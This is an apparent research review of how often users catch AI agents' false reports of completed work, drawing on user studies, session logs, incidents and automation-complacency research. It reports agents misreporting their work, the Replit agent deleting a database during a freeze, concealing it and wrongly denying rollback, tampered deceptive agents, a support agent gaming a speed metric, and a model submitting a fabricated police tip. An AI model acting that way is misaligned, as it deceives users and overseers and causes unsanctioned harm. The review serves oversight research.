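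More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, with beginners resolving 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures could easily shift, but the trend is statistically significant. People who often handed multi-step jobs to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its errors than people who rarely did.

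The particular defect mattered more than any of this. Nine of the twelve people (75%) who got the function that ignored refunds resolved its defect. Only one of twelve (8%) did so for a function that was meant to merge overlapping class times but also joined back-to-back classes. Average confidence on the two tasks was 4.50 and 4.08, respectively. The overall rate of 39.4% is an average over six defects the researchers chose, so six others could have produced a very different rate.

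That figure is also an average over two rounds. The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the required tests, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of what they found. Seeing a failure may also have made them more attentive for a short time. The first-round rate is probably the better guide to how often someone with no particular reason to doubt the agent would succeed.

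People might do better or worse with an invented action. The right check is often much simpler, since a user can find out whether an email went out by opening the Sent folder and doesn't have to think up a test with an equal refund. That should prevent many failures like the 23 in which participants checked only in a generic way. But Dissanayake and colleagues gave people the code, a place to run it and an explicit warning that the checks were incomplete. A user who reads "emailed" while doing something else gets no such prompting, so many more than six in 71 might not check at all.

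### Agents that someone has tampered with

People do much worse when they don't know there is anything to find. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online, most of them regular users of AI tools, and gave each of them three of nine tasks. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and picking a way to travel. The researchers had tampered with every agent so that it misled its user, but they presented the session as ordinary work.

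After the last task, participants answered a survey question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. A stricter measure counted only those who could also describe what had gone wrong.

Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% could say what was wrong. A small reminder next to every response raised the share who noticed to 20.0%. The third kind of warning appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before they could continue working. Even then, only 25.0% noticed a problem and 17.2% could say what was wrong.

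These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, while the tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed something, which is higher than any of the three rates.

The numbers are consistent if the rates count tasks rather than people. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of 549 tasks does, and 549 is three times 183. The other two rates are 36 and 45 of 180 tasks. On this reading, which is an inference from the arithmetic, participants noticed something odd in 14% of all tasks, and 28% of participants noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The group sizes remain a problem, because if they really were 183, 60 and 60, the assignment was not the even random split described in the text. That would make the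 comparison between warnings less reliable than the finding that detection was generally low.

The design could overstate or understate how often users notice. Every agent was deceptive, so there is no way to tell how many people would have reported something unusual about an honest one, and some of the 8.6% may have meant something unrelated. The strict measure may undercount detection, since a user can avoid harm by distrusting a result without being able to explain the fault. Participants also answered from memory after finishing all three tasks.

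Technical professionals did worse than everyone else in the study by Li and colleagues, but the gap is small enough that chance could easily have produced it. With the single disclaimer, the professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks and the others in 9.6%. Across all three kinds of warning, the figures were about 12% and 15%. Li and colleagues emphasize this gap and call it the "Expert's Paradox", but it is safer to conclude only that expertise didn't help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers caught more. The two results are compatible because skill helps people who are already inspecting the work, and the people in Li's study mostly weren't inspecting it.

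The study is limited as evidence about false completion reports because an outsider's tampering caused the deception, and most of it concerned the content of an answer, such as which candidate looked best, rather than whether the agent had carried out an action. Still, the participants were in much the same position as ordinary users. They had delegated a job, the result looked complete, and nobody had suggested checking it.

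Two smaller pieces of evidence support this, although neither measures how many false reports people catch. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with agents on simulated everyday jobs, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, and they readily put misplaced trust in an agent whose plan looked plausible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks on their own and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that works through a web browser. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that push people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Overseeing the agent narrowed participants' attention, and some missed things it did.

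### Judging one statement with the evidence beside it

The remaining experiment isolates a skill that every user needs, deciding whether a short, confident statement is true, although it involves no agent or action. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that the function's result must always meet. Language models had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. Participants had to say whether each one described the function correctly.

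They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They rejected only 26.1% of the correct assertions, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting.

The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. For this function, 92% of the participants who saw the correct assertion accepted it. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed whenever a shared element appeared more than once in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw it rejected it.

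Participants' confidence averaged about four out of five, regardless of whether the assertion or their judgment of it was correct. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. Unlike the times in *Looks Fine to Me*, these include no repair work, so they are better evidence that spotting an error takes longer than missing it.

Some of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that this would help, but it didn't. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made participants significantly less accurate than exact explanations did. These incomplete explanations also made participants more confident than no explanation did, with average ratings of 4.25 versus 3.99. A work report that describes most of a job and skips the rest is similar, though nobody has tested whether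 it has the same effect.

Neither years of programming nor skill in Python predicted how well people did. This doesn't fit well with the trend among Dissanayake's 36 participants, and this sample is more than twice as large. Experience may help people think of a good test to run, but help less when they can only read.

These participants knew that some of the statements were wrong, had the evidence in front of them and had nothing else to do, yet they still missed half of the errors. People who skim a work report between other jobs would probably do no better with claims of the same difficulty. But many claims about actions are easier to check. For example, a user who looks for the email can check "I sent the email" without any reasoning about repeated elements.

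### Illustration: 100 reports

The following calculation uses assumed numbers, because nobody has measured both of the quantities it needs for the same agent and the same users. Suppose an agent delivers 100 reports that say its work is complete. If a share f of them is false and users catch a share c of the false ones, the number of false reports that users accept is

100 × f × (1 − c)

The table uses three values each for the false share and the catch rate. A false share of 5% represents a fairly reliable agent, 12% is the earlier estimate for Advani's airline and retail tasks, and 36% is the rate of explicit false claims that Smyth and colleagues found in OverclaimBench. A catch rate of 10% is close to the rate for unsuspecting people using tampered agents, 40% is close to the overall rate for silent defects in code, and 75% is the rate for the easiest of those defects.

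| False reports among 100 | Accepted if users catch 10% | Accepted if users catch 40% | Accepted if users catch 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 32.4 | 21.6 | 9.0 |

Users who catch three quarters of the worst agent's false reports still accept nine, twice as many as inattentive users accept from the best agent. In the middle of the table, about one in 13 accepted reports is false (7.2 out of 95.2), assuming users accept every true report.

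The two shares may not be independent, although the table treats them as if they were. Users will probably start checking if one in three of the reports they get is false, and may stop if only one in a hundred is.

It also leaves out how often users would doubt true reports. Suppose users judged reports as the programmers judged assertions, doubting 49.0% of the false ones and 26.1% of the true ones. If 12 in 100 reports were false, users would question about 29 reports, of which only six would be false. They would accept the other six false reports.

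## How do false reports come to light in everyday use?

People discover false reports in everyday work when they check, when something stops working, or when another system shows something different. The evidence comes from interviews, logged conversations, forum posts and a few public incidents, and nearly all of it concerns programming.

### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

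The developers described four kinds of supervision. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often splitting the job into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent ran, they could watch its actions and interrupt it. Afterwards, they reviewed the result.

Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finish too quickly to be worth watching. When developers did suspect trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect cue, such as an unusually long running time. A fabricated action doesn't produce that cue, because an agent that skips the tests, for example, finishes sooner.

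The remaining check is the review at the end, where the developers relied on four shortcuts. The last column of this table is an inference, because the interviews did not measure which errors each shortcut misses.

| Shortcut | What the developer looks at | A false report that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | The plan agreed beforehand | The agent skipped a step and reported it as done |
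| Passing tests prove that the code is right | The test results | The tests passed but did not cover the promised behaviour |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | Summaries, file lists, parts of the code | One item is missing among many that are correct |
| The agent probably knows best in unfamiliar territory | The agent's own account | Almost any claim the developer can't judge |

One developer asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because results are easier to read than code. This works if the developer sees the test program's own output, but if the agent only describes the output, the developer is again relying on the agent's report. Another developer skimmed the agent's reasoning, changes and closing summary, and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said". The changes are real evidence, but the model wrote both the reasoning and the summary,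 so their agreement means little.

How carefully people check the code also depends on what it is for. One developer read and approved every line of software that other teams relied on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The interviewees were experienced and described their own habits, but nobody counted the errors they caught or missed. They mostly delegated small tasks, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who leave an agent to do a long task unsupervised.

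### What developers object to in logged sessions

Tang and colleagues collected logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support. Of the 16,118 that remained, about 3,640 (22.58%) involved an agent misreporting the status of its own work. Only breaking an explicit rule (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve several problems.

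In one session, a developer discovered a false report by using the feature, after the agent had wrongly confirmed that it worked. The developer had asked the agent to check again, item by item, that "task 211" was complete and working, and the agent answered that it had reviewed everything and that all ten parts were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it.

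Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. False reports may not have become more frequent, because their share also rises when other problems, such as faulty code, become rarer. When Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the increase was no longer statistically significant in either group. Misreporting has a larger share in command-line sessions (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors), and those sessions are concentrated in the later months, so part of the trend may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions.

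In the same study, only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, were visibly resolved in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures cover all kinds of problems, with no separate breakdown for misreporting.

The method can't show whether agents almost never admit false reports unprompted, because an episode counted only if the developer pushed back. Cases where an agent noticed its own false claim and corrected it before anyone complained were therefore unlikely to be included.

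Yang and colleagues studied what happens after a user challenges an agent's report. They drew their disputed cases from 1,221 of the misreporting annotations made by Tang's team, so the two studies overlap. The median follow-up took three user turns and 5.6 minutes of agent time. A few long cases raised the average to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, and the slowest tenth took at least nine turns or about 32 minutes.

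The false claims came to light in different ways. With the miscounted to-do list, the user remembered the earlier number, and the agent then had to correct a status file as well as its report. After the push to the wrong branch, the error was visible on the pull request's page, and the agent's first attempt to fix it also failed. In a third session, the user reran the build with new data and saw that the supposedly repaired display was still broken.

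In all three cases, the user compared the report with something other than the agent's own account: a remembered number, a web page, or a running program. Yang and colleagues don't count how often each kind of evidence leads users to challenge a report, so we can't tell from these cases which kind is most common.

Users were also unhappier in the disputed cases. Yang and colleagues classed 40.28% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was 30.71% without each user's first objection, still higher than in the random sample. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the false report about it.

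### What users post, and what they expect to notice

People also complain in public. Mittal and colleagues, a team largely from Microsoft, analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling a delegated task. These posts contained 6,623 separate instances of mishandling, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

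The agent had misreported its own actions in 679 instances (10.3%). This category, called execution misrepresentation, was the fourth largest. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored instructions (13.0%) or departed from the expected course of the work (11.5%).

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of tasks or reports. Complaints on Reddit are also a poor guide to which failures users experience. The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users and first asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read short scenarios, every category was familiar to at least some of them. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation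 of 0.03).

In the survey, the categories of failure that people rated as more serious tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice. Each participant judged five of the 23 categories, reading a scenario of about 150 words for each and rating how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Mittal and colleagues then ranked the categories on each scale and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was −0.61, where 1 would mean that the most serious failures were also the easiest to notice and −1 would mean that the order was exactly reversed. Misreported actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

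This is a correlation between participants' opinions of how serious a failure is and how likely they would be to miss it. Participants learned from the scenario what the agent did wrong and had to imagine not knowing it. The results also can't show which opinion influences the other. People may consider a failure more serious because they expect to miss it, as Mittal and colleagues suggest, or they may assume that anything serious must be well hidden. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and those who had experienced a failure tended to rate it differently from those who hadn't.

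The correlation also covers different kinds of failure, such as leaks of private data and unnecessary requests for permission, so it doesn't show whether the more harmful false reports are harder to spot than other false reports. A false claim to have paid a supplier may be much easier to discover than a false claim to have tidied a folder, because the supplier will complain.

For some problems, including misreporting, survey respondents proposed checking the agent's output by hand. For failures in general, they most often proposed changing the agent's instructions.

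### Why caught cases can't give a miss rate

All three collections depend mostly on somebody having noticed a problem. Suppose agents make N false reports, users notice a share c of them, and users who notice complain where a researcher can see it in a share v of cases. The number of visible cases is

N × c × v

Suppose a set of logs contains 100 complaints about false reports, and everyone who notices a false report complains. Users could have caught 80% of 125 false reports or 10% of 1,000, and the logs would contain the same 100 complaints.

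Some developers who spot a false claim fix the code without complaining, so the log looks the same as if they had never noticed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it affects some problems more than others, since people are more likely to object to an agent that breaks a rule than to a small bug they can fix themselves.

Researchers also exclude cases out of caution. The second pass in Tang's study rejected 13,778 candidate episodes, about 4,900 of them because the alleged failure was that the agent had not carried out a task, and the agent might have acted outside the chat log. That is a sensible reason, but a fabricated action would look the same in an incomplete log, so the filter may have removed some real fabrications. Yang and colleagues' follow-up study also required the agent to concede the point.

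The false reports that users catch probably also differ in kind from the ones they miss. Someone will eventually complain about a crash, but an agent's false claim to have checked two documents may never come up again.

Yang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using random sampling for their 37% figure. Researchers could get closer to a catch rate by reading what followed each sampled report and counting the false claims that the user challenged. That count would still leave out users who noticed a false claim and fixed the work themselves without saying so. The published results don't include such a count.

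Developers of AI models can search their own records for cases that no user has reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports on worrying behaviour that the company had observed over the previous six months. The incidents involved models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports can reveal failures that users missed, but six cases chosen by a company can't show how often such failures happen.

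### The Replit deletion and a count of failed submissions

The best-known incident took place in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after he had worked with it for nine days. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

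By his account, the agent then hid what it had done and falsely claimed that unit tests, small automatic checks on parts of a program, had passed. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying that the agent admitted the deletion only after he pressed it to explain why a batch process, a job that works through many records in one go, had failed.

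The first sign of trouble came from a program that needed the missing data. Public accounts are less clear about how long the deletion had gone unnoticed. The delay would have depended partly on when something next used the database. If the batch process had run once a month, Lemkin might have kept working for weeks with an agent that had destroyed his data.

After the admission, the agent falsely told Lemkin in the same conversation that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not bring the database back. He tried it anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. According to The Stack, Replit had already written in its quick-start guide that a rollback covers database changes. The agent's claim was about what a tool could do, not a completed action, but it shows the risk of using the agent to investigate itself. Lemkin might have believed it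 and given up on data that he could still recover.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The account of the concealment comes from Lemkin's posts and the chat records he shared, as Tom's Hardware notes.

A failed process alerted Lemkin, but the developer Roland Leth discovered a false report only while looking for something else. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (2026), Leth describes a feature on his website that notifies search engines when a page changes. The feature counted attempts, so it displayed the number of pages it had submitted even though the receiving service had rejected every one.

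The false number came from the website's software, not from an agent's work report, so this case is related but not a direct example. Leth, who works with the coding agent Claude Code, later reviewed his notes for that quarter and found a pattern he had not noticed at the time. Three separate features had shipped with the same defect, each reporting a success that nothing had verified. An agent can relay such a message without making anything up, and the user then reads a false report that matches the log.

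### Outside programming

The evidence about bookings, messages and errands is thin. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities devoted to using agents for research, writing and administrative work, and found only largely inactive ones with fewer than 100 members. Although 55% of the 73 survey participants gave agents administrative tasks, people who use agents this way leave no public logs comparable to those of programmers.

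Well-documented cases of an agent reporting a booking it never made or a message it never sent are hard to find. The closest is the experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent claimed to have removed a secret from its mailbox and the owner found the email still there on the provider's website. A Reddit post in Mittal's collection describes a customer-support agent that a company judged by how fast it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. A ticket's status is a kind of completion report, and the customers would be the first to know if it was false.

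Wrong actions are easier to find than missing ones. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why* (Landymore, November 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online grocery cart. Smith checked out without noticing, and 72 eggs arrived. When he asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list. Smith had written the list, so he could immediately reply that it had no such line.

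The agent did order the eggs, so it made no false report of completion. If it had claimed to order groceries but hadn't, Smith would have had to notice that nothing came, which takes a day or so. If an agent falsely reported sending an invoice to Dana, the user might not find out until the payment was overdue, and might blame Dana first.

An agent's action can go unnoticed for weeks when nobody is waiting for its result, as happened in Anthropic's own testing. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to complete tasks on random websites. On July 18, the model submitted an invented eyewitness account to the Philadelphia police through a form for tips about a real unsolved murder. The notification email went to spam. Although the test logs had contained a record of the submission from the start, Anthropic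 didn't discover it there until September 28, 72 days later. The incident involved an unnoticed action rather than a false report of one.

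## Why do users miss false reports?

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. They mostly studied pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, who monitored equipment that nearly always worked. A user who reads "I've emailed the invoice" has a similar job, although some of the older findings apply to it better than others.

### Keeping an eye on something that usually works

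Researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automatic system too little to catch its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the alternating rate.

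When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. They could evidently read the display, but attended to it less when they had other work. Someone who hands a job to an agent to do something else is in much the same position.

Undivided attention probably helps less with agents, though. Participants in the simulator could see signs of a malfunction on their screen, whereas a user has to open another program to see that the Sent folder is empty. The programmers who judged assertions in Kaufman's study had no other task and still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

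Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence, which leads to errors of omission and commission. A user makes an error of omission if an agent's report leaves out a failed filing and the user never thinks to ask about it. A user makes an error of commission if the agent falsely reports that an invoice was sent and the user writes to the client to demand payment. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. This is consistent with the poor results of the disclaimers that Li and colleagues tried.

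Failures are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance studies to argue that people can't monitor for rare failures, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In visual search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) also found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed a much larger share when the objects were rare than when half of the images contained one.

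These findings about attention only partly explain why users miss agents' false reports. Few users watch an agent for half an hour, and even a reader who never got tired couldn't find a false sentence by reading the report more closely, because it looks the same as a true one.

Bainbridge's other arguments apply better to AI agents. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. The operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like, but often can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The operator also needs what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowledge of the current state of things. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Users who ask an agent to send an invoice and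 later read only "Done" have none of the knowledge they would have gained by attaching the file and pressing "send" themselves.

### Norman's case against blaming automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that the problem is poor feedback, not automation itself. In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane then fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, an autopilot compensated for the imbalance caused by a fuel leak, and the crew found the problem in time because the second officer remarked that a fuel gauge was behaving oddly. Both autopilots turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, so the crews could have seen the compensation, but nothing drew their attention to it.

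Norman's third case involved no automation. A commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. United Airlines had earlier tested this in a simulator by having captains feign incapacity. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

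Norman then imagines a captain who hands the plane to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine weakened, the first officer would probably mention having to correct the plane more and more. For the captain, the flying is automated either way, but the first officer's comments would give the captain a chance to notice the fault.

Norman's argument applies to agents only if feedback means information that depends on what actually happened. Agents already produce a running commentary on their work, but it differs from a first officer's remark, which is useful because the officer has felt the pull on the wheel. An agent's commentary needn't depend on what happened in the mailbox, so a longer commentary doesn't necessarily give the user more information. The Cape Cod crash also has a parallel with agents. If an agent never mentions its failures, a report with no mention of failure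 doesn't help the user tell whether the task succeeded.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening, it ran aground ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the position error to a loose cable.

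The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from an earlier one using only heading and speed. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot kept using the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, and the map on the console looked the same as before. Meanwhile, wind and sea from the east-northeast slowly pushed the ship off its track.

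The officers did make checks, and the ship had other instruments that would have exposed the error:

| Check | Where its information came from | What happened on the voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The same GPS receiver | They agreed with the map |
| Alarm for a difference of more than 200 metres between two position estimates | The same compass and speed log for both estimates | The estimates matched, so it stayed silent |
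| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Transmitters on land | It worked, but officers did not cross-check it properly against the GPS |
| Depth alarm | The ship's echo sounder | It was set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of three metres |
| Radar | Echoes from land and buoys | The last officer on watch used the six-mile range, and Nantucket was farther away |
| Lookouts | Their own eyes | They reported unexpected lights, but the officer did not act |

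Only the first two checks were in regular use, and neither could reveal the fault because both relied on the data that needed checking. A user makes the same mistake by comparing an agent's report with a to-do list that the agent has ticked off itself. The Sent folder is more like Loran-C, since the mail service writes it. (The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must have been by then, and the NTSB concluded that the crew was not deliberately cross-checking the two.)

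The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it gave none because nobody had changed a setting that made sense in port. Earlier GPS faults had made the map jump about and usually set off the position alarm, so a steady map and a silent alarm wrongly suggested to the crew that all was well. Similarly, many users of agents have probably learned from error messages to assume that an action worked if no error appears.

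The captain sensibly asked whether the ship had passed the two buoys that mark the start of the shipping lane to Boston. The chief officer had seen a radar target about where and when he expected the first buoy, and he told the captain that the ship had passed it. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun had kept the chief officer from seeing it, but he didn't mention this and the captain didn't ask.

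The second officer never saw the second buoy, but he told the captain that he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to show the buoy. The captain therefore received a false report of a completed check, based on the same GPS display that the check should have tested. A user can run into the same problem by asking an agent, "Did you really send it?"

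The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The accident therefore only partly supports Norman's argument. Better feedback would have helped, and the NTSB thought an autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the grounding. But the second officer still trusted the map after the lookouts told him about red lights that ships in the lane don't normally see, and then about blue and white water dead ahead.

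### What is different about agents

A false statement in an agent's work report can look as polished as a true one and include the same kinds of details, such as file names and counts. The Royal Majesty's receiver, by contrast, displayed "DR" when it was estimating the ship's position by dead reckoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that applies the older research to agents, cites studies in which people took fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Those studies were about generated text rather than reports of actions.

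Most of a false report may also be true. In Yang's study, the agent that pushed to the wrong branch had done the rest of the work. Suppose a report makes four claims, the median in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, and one is false. A user who checks one claim at random will find the false one only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the user will check a true claim and have more reason to trust the rest. Some users accept a result because the process behind it looked reasonable.

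Reading everything an agent produces is often impractical. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs are long, arrive quickly and sit in different places. Users are also trying to do their own work while supervising the agent. When agents keep asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving.

The evidence on how tiring it is to check an AI's work comes mainly from programming. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants do three Python tasks either without AI or with one of three kinds of assistant, all running on the same model. The assistants lowered immediate workload, sped up the work and improved its correctness. Fan and colleagues also measured verification load using failures, pauses, switches between activities, rewritten code and the time before the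 first compile. This load partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite effect on workload. AI assistance made understanding existing code more demanding, regardless of code size or programmer experience. The paper attributes this to programmers having to manage and check the assistant while still having to understand the code. Both results can be right, because an assistant that writes code removes a large part of the job, while programmers still have to read code that an assistant explains. Reviewing an agent's finished work seems closer to understanding existing code, although neither experiment tested reports of completed actions.

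A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", but found the work harder than before.

Users often aren't watching while the agent works. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran. Another would give the agent a prompt, do something else, and come back only to look at what it had built. The Royal Majesty's officers were on the bridge and could have noticed the lights, but a user who wasn't watching has to reconstruct what happened from the records that the agent and the software kept.

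Mitchell and colleagues also claim that people who delegate a task lose the skills they need to oversee it. Bainbridge said the same of plant operators. Much of the newer evidence comes from people writing essays or using chatbots, so it is still uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose these skills.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so it doesn't always pay. Let p be the chance that a report is false, L the loss if nobody corrects it, and c the cost of a check. If the check always exposes a false report in time, it pays when

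p × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/L. The figures below are invented and value a user's time at $1 a minute.

| Report | Check | Cost c | Loss L | Check pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've tidied your downloads" | Look in the folder | $1 | $5 | 20% |
| "I've emailed the invoice" | Open the Sent folder and the attachment | $1 | $50 | 2% |
| "I've emailed the invoice" | Read the entire log | $20 | $50 | 40% |
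| "I've backed up the database", before a deletion | Restore part of the backup | $30 | $30,000 | 0.1% |

The same report about an invoice can be well worth checking in the Sent folder but not in the log. A check that exposes only a fraction d of false reports is also worth less, so the condition becomes p × d × L > c. If d were 39.4%, the success rate for silent defects in code, the threshold for the invoice would rise from 2% to about 5%. That success rate would be strangely low for opening a Sent folder, but it may be about right for a quick look at unfamiliar code.

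Users don't know p and have to estimate it from experience. Suppose someone starts out believing that one report in ten is false, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen ten reports and found one false. After n further reports with no sign of trouble, a standard way of updating gives the estimate

p = 1 / (10 + n)

The estimate falls to 5% after ten reports and 2% after 40. The expected loss from an unchecked invoice is then 2% of $50, or $1, which equals the cost of the check, so this user stops checking after one more clean report.

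A report with no sign of trouble can still be false. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are false. If the user noticed every false report, the chance of seeing 40 clean reports in a row would be only 13% (0.95 to the power of 40). But if the user notices just one false report in ten, they see a failure in only 0.5% of reports, and the chance of a clean run is 82%. A user who allowed for this would still put the rate of false reports at about 7% after 40 clean reports, well above the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. A user who stops checking loses $2.50 per report on average to save $1 on the check.

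Once users stop checking, they also find it harder to correct their estimate, because the checks were their main source of evidence. Each check therefore has some value beyond the report at hand, and the simple formula leaves that value out. In a later essay, Norman wrote that automation was most dangerous "when it was mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work.

One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI system's work at first, but later decided, "Okay, I can offload this." The team's experiment suggests that this can happen quickly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers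 adjusted for difficulty.

### Is skipping the check simply rational?

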